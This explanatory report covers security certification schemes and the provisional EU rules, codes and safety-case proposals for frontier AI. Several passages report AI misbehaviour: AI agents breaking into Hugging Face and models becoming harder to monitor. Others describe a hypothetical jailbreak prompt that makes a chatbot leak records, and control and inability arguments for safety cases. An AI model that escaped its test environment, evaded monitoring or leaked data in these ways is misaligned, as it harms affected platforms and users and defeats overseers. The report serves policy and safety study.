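Two spectacular failures cannot show whether certified products are generally more secure. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this across all product types. Their software downloaded the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official portal and matched product names and versions against the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of published flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

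They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates (5%) and 274 archived ones (7%). These figures are probably much too low, because the software could match only 684 of the certificates to a product name in the database. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, because products are more likely to be in the database if somebody has reported a flaw in them. The true rate could be almost anywhere between these figures.

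About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The rest were already public by then, though the maker may have patched them in the certified version. The most common kinds, such as buffer overflows (in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it), were much the same as those in uncertified open-source software.

The researchers then tested whether closer examination went with fewer or less serious flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more of one always goes with less of the other) through 0 (no relation) to +1:

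| Assurance requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Handling of reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Products with higher assurance levels had only slightly fewer vulnerabilities, but theirs were less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the link between level and severity strong, which is generous, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The correlation also does not prove that evaluation reduced the severity, because makers may seek high levels for small, simple products that would have had fewer dangerous flaws anyway.

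In the last row, makers that accepted stricter duties to handle reported flaws had slightly more vulnerabilities on record, perhaps because they reported more of them. A low count of recorded vulnerabilities can therefore mean either that a product is secure or that its maker reports few flaws.

### Who chooses the laboratory

A product's maker chooses a licensed laboratory and pays for the evaluation, but the buyers rely on the result. Moore calls the consequence "test-shopping" in *Economics*, a set of lecture slides on security policy. The two laboratories that scored the voltage attack on the USB stick gave it 15 and 13, and a maker seeking EAL4 would take its next product to the one that gave 15. Standards can slip even if every laboratory is honest, because the lenient ones will get more work. Janovsky and colleagues see the same conflict of interest, though their data cannot show how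 often laboratories give way to it.

Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, treat certification as a question of incentives and warn that it "can very easily end up as spin rather than substance". Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace most security certification in banking to the Ware Report, which a task force wrote for the US Department of Defense in 1970. The department wanted to protect its own classified information and would have suffered from a careless check, whereas a card maker that pays for a certificate bears only part of the loss when a bank's customers are robbed. The three researchers argue that departures from the Ware Report's recommendations can explain why flaws in certified banking systems came to light so late.

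The maker also has a large say in what the laboratory examines. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the maker works out what evidence the requirements call for. Laboratories add their own tests, but the maker's documents guide their work, and a weakness missing from those documents is harder to find.

The assumptions behind an evaluation can matter more than the tests. One certified network camera passed its evaluation on the assumption that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. An evaluation of Windows at EAL4 assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. Both certificates were valid for those conditions, but few buyers check whether their office meets them.

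Makers can use the same boundary to set aside a flaw found later. They may release small fixes as "maintenance updates" without a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. In one, the maker only told users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. In another, the maker fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before certification. In several, makers declared a flaw to be outside the evaluated part of the product and gave their reasoning only in a confidential report.

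Buyers have long doubted that certification is worth the price. Nextgov's *Facing the bottom line* (2003) reported that US civilian agencies showed no sign of adopting the criteria, and that defence and intelligence agencies alone were too small a market to justify the cost to vendors. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the American scheme. Vendors reported that an EAL4 evaluation could cost several hundred thousand dollars and take up to two years, a long time in the life of a software product. The auditors credited evaluations with finding flaws and improving vendors' development methods, but found that the scheme lacked adequate performance measures to show how much more secure the evaluated products were. Janovsky and colleagues, who published their figures 17 years later, had to assemble the data themselves.

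### The defence: smart cards

Defenders of the criteria cite smart cards and the jointly maintained rules for rating attacks on them. They argue that smart card evaluators learn about as fast as the attackers.

The vulnerability database seems to support them. Janovsky and colleagues found only two vulnerabilities in certified smart cards, ROCA and a 2021 attack on a chip in Google's Titan security key, which affected 23 certificates in total. But the smart-card industry does not use that database as its main channel for reporting flaws, so the researchers left smart cards out of their statistics.

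The effort an attack takes is better evidence. Researchers needed physical possession of a Titan key for about ten hours to copy it, and EUCLEAK took Roche two years to develop. Ordinary software often has flaws that anyone can exploit over the internet. Roche, who tests secure chips for a living, still recommends them. When Infineon offered him a chip with the patched library, he declined to check it and left that to the licensed laboratories, because they can read the source code.

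ROCA is a counterexample because it needed no physical access. Other cases show that the shared knowledge does not always reach the people who assemble a card. In 2019 researchers recovered keys from a certified smart card, the Athena IDProtect, by timing its signatures. The card used another company's certified library, which offered both "secure" and "fast" functions, and the fast ones had no protection against timing attacks. The card's developers had probably used the fast ones by mistake. The library's documentation described the difference, but the evaluators of the finished card did not catch the error.

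Sharing known attacks protects new products against those attacks. Laboratories can now test every chip for the leak that Roche found, and a similar division chain is unlikely to pass again. But sharing could not have helped with a method that nobody in the group had thought of, and people who read the same papers and discuss the same attacks are likely to have the same blind spots. No published figures compare how many weaknesses laboratories find and makers quietly repair with how many the laboratories miss, so the claim that evaluators keep pace rests largely on the testimony of the people involved.

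### American profiles and European expiry dates

The United States responded to the cost and delay by moving its scheme, from about 2009, from EALs towards protection profiles with prescribed tests. The scheme now accepts only products that conform exactly to an approved profile. Evaluations are shorter, and because the tests leave little to judgement, a maker gains little by choosing a lenient laboratory.

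Prescribed tests would not have caught ROCA. A profile could include a test for it today, since dividing a few keys by 11 takes seconds, but nobody would have written that test in 2012. Prescribed tests suit products such as routers and operating systems, where most attackers use published weaknesses and a prompt update is more useful than a deep examination of an old version.

The European Union kept deep evaluations and added duties that apply after certification. The Commission adopted the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC) in January 2024, and it has applied since 27 February 2025. National schemes had until 27 February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way, so EUCC has now replaced them for the products it covers.

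An EUCC certificate has one of two levels, "substantial" or "high", depending mainly on the depth of the vulnerability analysis, and normally lasts no more than five years. The holder must watch for new vulnerabilities, analyse whether they affect the product and report the result to the certification body. If the holder does not deal with the problem, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. National authorities monitor holders and laboratories. The EU's cybersecurity agency publishes the certificates, including withdrawn and expired ones, which partly provides the public record that Janovsky and colleagues found missing.

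These rules would have changed how both Infineon flaws were handled. After ROCA, the chip maker would have had to give its certifier an analysis of each affected certificate, and Estonia would have been more likely to hear about the flaw before September. It is less clear that the rules would have led to earlier discovery. One of the EUCLEAK chips, the M7893 B11, went through five certifications between 2014 and 2022, more often than a five-year limit requires, and none of them exposed the flaw. An expiry date forces a new evaluation but doesn't ensure that the evaluators use different methods. Under EUCC, the maker also still chooses and pays the laboratory.

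### Applying the criteria to AI products

Laboratories already use the criteria on products that contain machine learning. The most established area is biometric recognition, such as unlocking a phone with a face or a fingerprint. A protection profile module sets the requirements, and supporting documents describe how to fool the sensors with photographs, masks or artificial fingers. The laboratory checks the error rates and tries these tricks without examining the trained model's internals, so it does not need to know why the model accepts or rejects a face.

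Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems can also use a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme to show that they meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must first list the scheme for this purpose, and the certificate counts only for the requirements it covers. A provider would still need a security target that fits its system.

A customer-service chatbot built on a language model shows why writing one is difficult. Suppose a bank wants a certificate stating that the chatbot never reveals one customer's records to another. Reading the source code would not help the evaluators much, because the model's weights determine which messages would make it reveal a record. They would have to attack it by typing messages. If an expert took three weeks to find a message that worked and then posted it online, anyone could paste it into the chat window. On the points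 table, this attack would score 0 for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and the product would fail at every level. The bank could retrain the model to refuse that message, but the evaluators would have to start again with the new version.

The bank could also draw the boundary differently. If a conventional program checked each customer's identity and gave the model only that customer's records, the model could not leak anyone else's, whatever people typed. Evaluators know how to examine such a program. The certificate would then cover the access control but not the chatbot's answers.

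## The provisional rules that now govern frontier AI

The bank could leave its chatbot's answers out of the certificate, but the company that trained the underlying model cannot exclude the model's answers in the same way, because other customers will use the model to write software, answer medical questions or, in a few cases, plan a cyberattack. The company has to show that the model itself is acceptably safe, and there is no harmonised standard for doing so. At the end of 2026, the main guides for developers of frontier AI are a voluntary EU code of practice and the companies' own policies.

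### What nobody can measure reliably

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, publishes one of the best-known measures of their general ability. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The strongest models have now reached the limit of what METR's task suite can measure, so researchers can't use it to estimate how long their time horizons are.

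Suppose only five tasks in a suite take people more than a day, and a model completes four of them. A model that could do only half of such tasks would complete at least four of the five about 19% of the time, so the result does not establish that the model's horizon exceeds a day. More long tasks would help, but each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work.

Benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions, become less useful in a similar way. The best models now answer nearly every question correctly on some benchmarks, and researchers have abandoned others because the questions or answers were faulty. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably learned some of the wrong answers from its training data.

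Several developers also set a threshold for AI research and development, the point at which a model could do much of the work of the people who build it. Developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed this threshold, without an outside test. They may ask their engineers whether it could replace a junior colleague, but those engineers work for the company that wants to release the model.

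Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a model can also respond differently to identical inputs, and that the laboratory controls that suppress this variation often fail to reproduce the conditions of real use. The variation matters most for rare failures. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a tester who sends the request 20 times has a 98% chance of recording a perfect score, while somebody who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards treat a result as reproducible if the measured property stays stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. Two laboratories could then agree on a result, though a committee would still have to decide how much variation is acceptable.

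Food safety experts can set a numerical limit on lead because they have laboratory tests and decades of experience with the same foods. In *Standard Setting*, a guide updated in 2025, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) think such limits are unlikely even for the AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, because the field is too diverse and too new. Setting them for general-purpose models is even harder, since nobody can say in advance what people will use them for.

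### A code of practice in place of a standard

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect against theft of the models and report serious incidents. In 2025 these models included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

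These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, before anyone had begun to write a standard for them. The Act provides for a code of practice in the meantime. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission released the text on 10 July 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until harmonised standards for these models exist. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

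Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other means. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A signatory may therefore still have to persuade the authorities that its measures were sufficient.

The Code resembles a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), but it has no expiry date that would force a decision about its future. Providers can rely on it until a harmonised standard replaces it.

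### What signatories must argue, measure and update

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that only providers of models with systemic risk need to consider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

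Each signatory first adopts a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. The framework must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. For each risk, it normally defines tiers based on what a model can do, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the current model's level.

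Suppose a developer sets its upper tier for cyberattacks at a model that breaks into a simulated company network in half of its attempts. In testing, the model succeeds in three of 20 attempts. Allowing for the small sample, its true success rate could be as high as about 34%, which is still below the tier. But the result depends on the tools and instructions that the testers gave the model. If an outside group later wrote better instructions and the model succeeded 11 times out of 20, it would have crossed the tier with no change to its weights. The developer would also have to defend its choice of 50%, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a figure.

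The Code therefore sets requirements for test quality. METR's (2025) template for frameworks that follow the Code lists internal validity (the test measures the model's ability and not some flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. It also includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and safety margins. A developer can document all of these carefully and still use a task suite that has become too easy for its model.

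Before release, the signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the model's systemic risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition would be the publication of better attack tools. The report thus has much the same function as a safety case, although the Code does not prescribe how to structure the argument. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

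The Code also sets intervals for revision. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if something, such as a serious incident or a major change in how it develops models, gives it reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that its staff are not following it. It must then update the framework where necessary and record in a changelog what it changed and why. For its most capable models, it must normally also update the Model Report at least every six months. These intervals are much shorter than the five years that ISO allows before the first review of a standard. However, they apply to each company's documents, so a developer can review its framework on time while the Code itself goes out of date.

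Some of the organisational requirements were unclear enough to need a separate study. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was published 15 months after the Code. It analyses what the commitment means, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a detailed checklist. The checklist consists of recommendations, unlike the Common Criteria's interpretations, which are mandatory.

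### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the market. Providers can also face fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though a vice-president reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A provider that gives false or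 incomplete answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answers should show whether each company revisited its safety argument after an incident. For instance, a company that had claimed its agents could not leave their test environment would have to explain why it had believed this and what it now claims.

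The AI Office still depends heavily on what the companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example on evaluation results and on how much computing power a company has used.

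One way to check them is embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could see failed tests that a Model Report leaves out, and could repeat the network break-in with their own instructions. Much about the practice is still unsettled. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, an invitation to a January 2027 workshop, the AI Office asks what qualifications embedded evaluators need, whether they should see training data and models that the company uses only internally, what they may publish, and on what grounds a developer may delay or redact their findings. It also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of evaluators, which are meant to keep evaluators from growing too close to developers, as laboratories can with their regular customers.

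### No standard for general-purpose models is under way

The Act allows the Commission to request standards on the duties of general-purpose model providers, "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). As of October 2026, the Commission had not issued such a request, according to European Parliament Research. Its existing request supports the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission lists ten subjects in that request, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

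The request went to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, describes the committee's projects in November 2025. None was specifically about general-purpose models or systemic risk. The closest was a joint project with ISO and IEC on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. A test of accuracy would do little to answer the questions the Code raises, because a model that gives accurate instructions for a cyberattack would score well on it.

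On 30 September 2025 the board that oversees the work of CEN and CENELEC postponed registering any new AI project outside the Commission's request until the public consultation on the requested standards was complete. The committee therefore could not have started a standard on frontier models before then unless the Commission had requested one.

The delay was partly deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code in practice before starting on standards, and that companies might not have legal certainty until at least 2030. Testing first is reasonable while the subject is unsettled, because a standards committee could then draw on several years of frameworks, Model Reports and incidents. This works only if someone collects that experience in a form the committee can use, but much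 of it is confidential.

The date of 2030 is consistent with experience so far. JTC 21 took about 41 months from the Commission's request in May 2023 to publish its first harmonised standard. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a first standard for general-purpose models in June 2030. By then, a developer that had a framework in August 2025 would have had to reassess it at least four times.

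### Why the other AI standards are late

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The expected completion date for its standards kept moving:

| Date of forecast | When the standards were expected |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | By 30 April 2025, in the Commission's request |
| August 2024 | By the end of 2025 |
| November 2024 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | Some not until 2026 |
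| May 2025 | Most shortly after August 2026, covering only part of the Act's requirements |
| September 2025 | The first ones in the second half of 2026 |

The Commission renewed its request in June 2025. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025, but JTC 21's own presentation to EU governments, in Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the presentation took place in September 2025 and refers to the deadline as still ahead. Whichever date is right, the committee missed the deadline.

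JTC 21 gave governments several reasons for the delay. The subject is technically complex, the standards are the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts were new to writing standards. Pouget and colleagues point out that the experts are also volunteers, unpaid by CEN and CENELEC. The law itself was unfinished for the first three years. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but legislators did not publish the final Act until July 2024, and the Commission then had to amend its request to match.

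The committee could not simply adopt international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI within an organisation, differs in its aims and definitions from the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard. The experts must agree on a harmonised standard, and the Commission must find that it meets the legal requirements.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would complete the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. The boards also shortened the approval process. Normally, national bodies comment on a draft in a public consultation called the Enquiry, the experts revise it, and the national bodies then hold a Formal Vote. Under the new measures, a draft that gets a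 positive result at the Enquiry can go straight to publication, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version, which it begins preparing immediately.

A text published in this way would have the status of a full standard, but its content would still be provisional. If a national body pointed out during the Enquiry that a test method gives different results in different laboratories, and the draft passed anyway, companies would buy and apply a standard with a known defect. If the Commission accepted it, they would be presumed to comply with the law. Users of a PAS on the same subject would at least know that it was temporary. The Commission's review is therefore an important safeguard, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements.

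Some experts on the committee objected to the measures, and its chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already begun an inquiry that summer into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome on 27 November 2026. Critics had complained that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process and that it takes place in private. A small drafting group saves time but makes both problems worse.

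The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. JTC 21's working group agreed on the draft unanimously, the Enquiry ran until 22 January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published the standard that October. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, so providers of high-risk systems that follow it are presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which concerns how a company organises its work. Quality management was probably the easiest subject on the list to agree on, since a committee can describe a procedure for recording test results without knowing which results are good enough. The other standards were still under development in October.

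In May 2026 legislators adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were missing. They had let the duties for general-purpose models apply on schedule, with a code of practice in place of standards.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed rules that would cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The proposal would give interim outputs a legal function by letting companies use them to support a claim of conformity. It would also clarify when the Commission may issue "common specifications" if standards are late. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree. Even four years is long compared with the time frontier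 models take to outgrow their tests.

### Drafts and company policies outside the EU system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries to save time at the start of the process by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts based on public comments, and passing them to standards bodies to build on. The first subjects included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. A committee that starts from a full draft can skip months of discussion about what the document should contain, but it still has to reach consensus, which JTC 21 found slow even when it had drafts. A zero draft has less authority than a PAS because no national body has voted on it.

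Internationally, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI is using Technical Specifications, which are provisional documents that committees can renew. ETUC lists projects for specifications on addressing the risks of generative AI, assessing the reliability of AI systems, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teaming specification could help a frontier developer plan the network break-in tests and describe them so that others can repeat them. However, the titles cover generative AI in general, and none of the listed projects deals specifically with frontier models or sets a tier at which a developer must stop.

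Companies therefore mostly decide whether to stop under their own frameworks, which they can revise whenever they like. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development. Under a standard, a committee would have had to agree to such a change, and objectors would have had a right to be heard. The Code partly limits this freedom, because a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and it must record changes to its framework and the reasons for them. But the signatory itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, so a company that no longer promises to pause can continue development and still comply if it judges that they are.

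In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Researchers had already suggested safety cases for AI models, but mostly as a condition for release. During training the finished model does not yet exist, so the developer would have to argue from tests of intermediate versions and a forecast of what further training will add. In the earlier example, a half-trained model that breaks into the network in 15% of attempts might move past the 50% tier before the next test. The developer would need evidence about how quickly such abilities grow and would have to test often enough to stop in time. It would also need an assessor who could refuse permission, because otherwise the company would be approving its own safety case.

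## What the cases share and what frontier AI could borrow

A frontier developer that judges its own safety case is in much the same position as a carmaker that follows ISO 21448. A smart-card maker has to satisfy a laboratory and then a certification body. The four older standards differ on several points of this kind:

| | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
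| What was unsettled | How to show that unknown hazardous scenarios are rare | How to specify and check a component that learns from examples | How to test a driverless vehicle, and how safe is safe enough | How to measure security against attackers who adapt |
| Status at first publication | Provisional specification (2019) | Provisional specification (2024) | American consensus standard (2020) | Government criteria (1996), full standard from 1999 |
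| What conformity means | The developer has argued that it met the objectives | The developer met the objectives and has the required documents | The safety case covers the listed topics or justifies leaving them out | The product meets its maker's claims, as far as an examination of a stated depth can tell |
| Who judges | The developer, and auditors where approval rules require them | The developer, or an assessor whom a customer or regulator requires | The development team, then an independent assessor who may be an employee | A licensed laboratory that the maker pays, then a certification body |
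| Months between editions | 41 | No second edition; work on a full replacement began after 22 | 23, then 12; none since March 2023 | About 36, 84, 190 and 45 |
| Evidence of effect | Regulators rely on it, but there is no known comparison of accidents | Worked examples only | One outside review that used it among other standards | No link between assurance level and number of known flaws; a weak link with lower severity |

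Researchers have compared the records of many products for only one of the four standards, the Common Criteria. Outsiders mostly do not know which vehicles conform to the other three, so they cannot compare conforming vehicles with the rest.

### A structured judgement in place of a measurement

All four committees lacked a measurement they wanted. Nobody could test-drive a car long enough to establish its death rate, describe a pedestrian in pixel values, or predict how many thieves would break into a USB stick. Each committee instead asked for a structured judgement and specified what the judge should examine. The Common Criteria come closest to a measurement, with a score and a pass mark, but the score is an expert estimate.

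A structured judgement is easier to check and repeat, but it can still be wrong. Evaluators followed a detailed methodology in about 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips and missed the same timing leak each time.

The standards also differ in what happens after release. The vehicle standards now expect manufacturers to collect data from the road and act on it. A Common Criteria certificate described one version of a product at one time, with no duty to watch for new vulnerabilities until the EU imposed one on certificate holders in 2025. In both cases, the committee that wrote the standard learns of a problem only if somebody reports it. A carmaker could repeatedly correct the same weakness in its safety case, and the next edition of the standard might still not cover it.

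Expiry dates seem to have had some effect on revision. Both provisional specifications had replacement projects under way long before they were due to lapse, while UL 4600, which has no deadline, has not had a new edition since March 2023. Three documents are too few to prove that deadlines work, and a deadline forces a committee to decide but doesn't ensure a good decision.

The lack of evidence also weakens the proposals for frontier AI, which rely heavily on these precedents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases but acknowledges that little empirical evidence shows they work and that such evidence is hard to produce. It adds that practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is evidence of perceived benefits and not of fewer accidents.

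### What a provisional specification could do

A provisional specification would let developers describe their tests in the same terms without claiming that the tests are the right ones. For example, two companies could each report how many attempts a model made to break into a network and which tools it had. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) suits this purpose better than a Technical Specification, because its committee cannot keep renewing it.

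Scientists have done something similar outside the standards bodies. The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, published in 2015, recommend that journals require openness about data and methods. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), thousands of journals and organisations used them before a substantially updated version came out in 2025, after public comment. The 2026 guidelines are intended as a starting point for the same process in trials that measure how much AI helps people with a task. They suggest that institutions turn individual items, such as registering a trial in advance, into formal requirements as the field matures.

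Even provisional documents can be slow to produce. ISO/PAS 8800 took more than two years. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, consider the PAS process slow compared with AI development. They also see a risk of corporate capture, because outside organisations can write a specification and submit it for approval with less scrutiny than a full standard receives.

Governments have begun to publish guidance outside the formal standards process. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links public institutes in nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a best-practice document. This avoided a ballot of national standards bodies, but it gives the document less authority than an ISO text.

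The greater danger is that people will treat a provisional document as final once a law refers to it. Something like this has already happened to the points table in the Common Criteria methodology, which went from guidance to requirement without new evidence for its values. The EU's October 2026 proposal on standards would give interim documents a legal function too. Suppose a regulation required developers to follow a PAS on testing models for cyberattacks. When the PAS expired after six years, the regulator would have to enforce a withdrawn text or leave a gap in the law, and companies that had built their test systems around it would lobby to keep it. Legislators could reduce this pressure by citing a dated edition and letting the reference lapse on the same day as the document.

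The AI Act raises a further difficulty because it requires "state of the art" techniques. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, report that the Commission takes this to mean established and proven methods, and excludes those that are not technologically mature enough. A provisional specification on frontier testing would consist largely of immature methods, so a developer could follow it carefully and still not know whether it had met the legal standard.

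### Proposals for frontier safety cases

Three papers from 2024 set the terms of the debate about safety cases for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the model cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards.
- Control: the model cannot do it with the safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do it but will reliably behave as intended.
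- Deference: AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

Buhl and colleagues say a safety case would contain a scope, safety objectives, arguments and evidence. They distinguish it from a company's safety framework, which is a policy for all of the company's models. A framework might allow the release of any model that scores below a threshold. A model's safety case would have to show that the model scored below the threshold and explain why the threshold is set at the right level.

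Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch of a safety case, for a model that anyone with a free account can use, defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test could confirm that the risk was lower, because by the formula for test-driving, 95% confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event. The sketch instead relies on tests of dangerous abilities and on experts' judgement of where the red lines should be. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a real safety case of this form would be sufficient.

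Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) went into more detail on a single risk, cyberattacks, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Several of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template supports an inability argument in several steps.

The developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of help and a target. In one, the AI model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer looks for the easiest ways to cause harm, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

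The developer then chooses proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for the real attack. These are mostly "capture the flag" competitions, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer needs evidence, such as expert opinion or trials with people, that success in these exercises predicts success in real attacks.

Next the developer tests the model in several ways, for instance alone, under human direction, or as an assistant to novices. The results should show that the model does not raise an attacker to the next level of skill. The developer also records defeaters, such as the possibility that the model did badly only because the testers gave it poor tools.

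The template is useful because it exposes assumptions that test scores leave out. A developer that reports only "the model solved 12% of the exercises" doesn't explain why 12% is reassuring. But the template covers only part of a safety case, and Goemans and colleagues don't address the overall claim that the model is acceptably safe. They use a qualitative limit because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and a number would suggest more rigour than the method has. They expect someone else to weigh the model's benefits and decide how much risk is acceptable.

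Novel attacks are the template's weakest point. Nobody can list exercises for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so the developer instead commits to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case if any appear, and respond effectively. These commitments support the claim that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and act on it, but not the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of one, since the first victims would be harmed before the developer could respond.

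An inability argument also stops working once a model can do what the developer says it cannot. The developer must then argue that its safeguards are sufficient or that the model is trustworthy. The UK institute has also published a sketch of a control argument, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable systems.

### Objections from safety engineers

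In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the literature on frontier AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. They point out that it justifies safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That precedent doesn't support frontier developers who borrow the name but not the methods.

Their main complaint is that frontier safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. A frontier safety case built the same way would begin before training, because a developer who starts with the finished model can show little more than that testers found nothing wrong. It might explain why the developer left certain material on pathogens out of the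 training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

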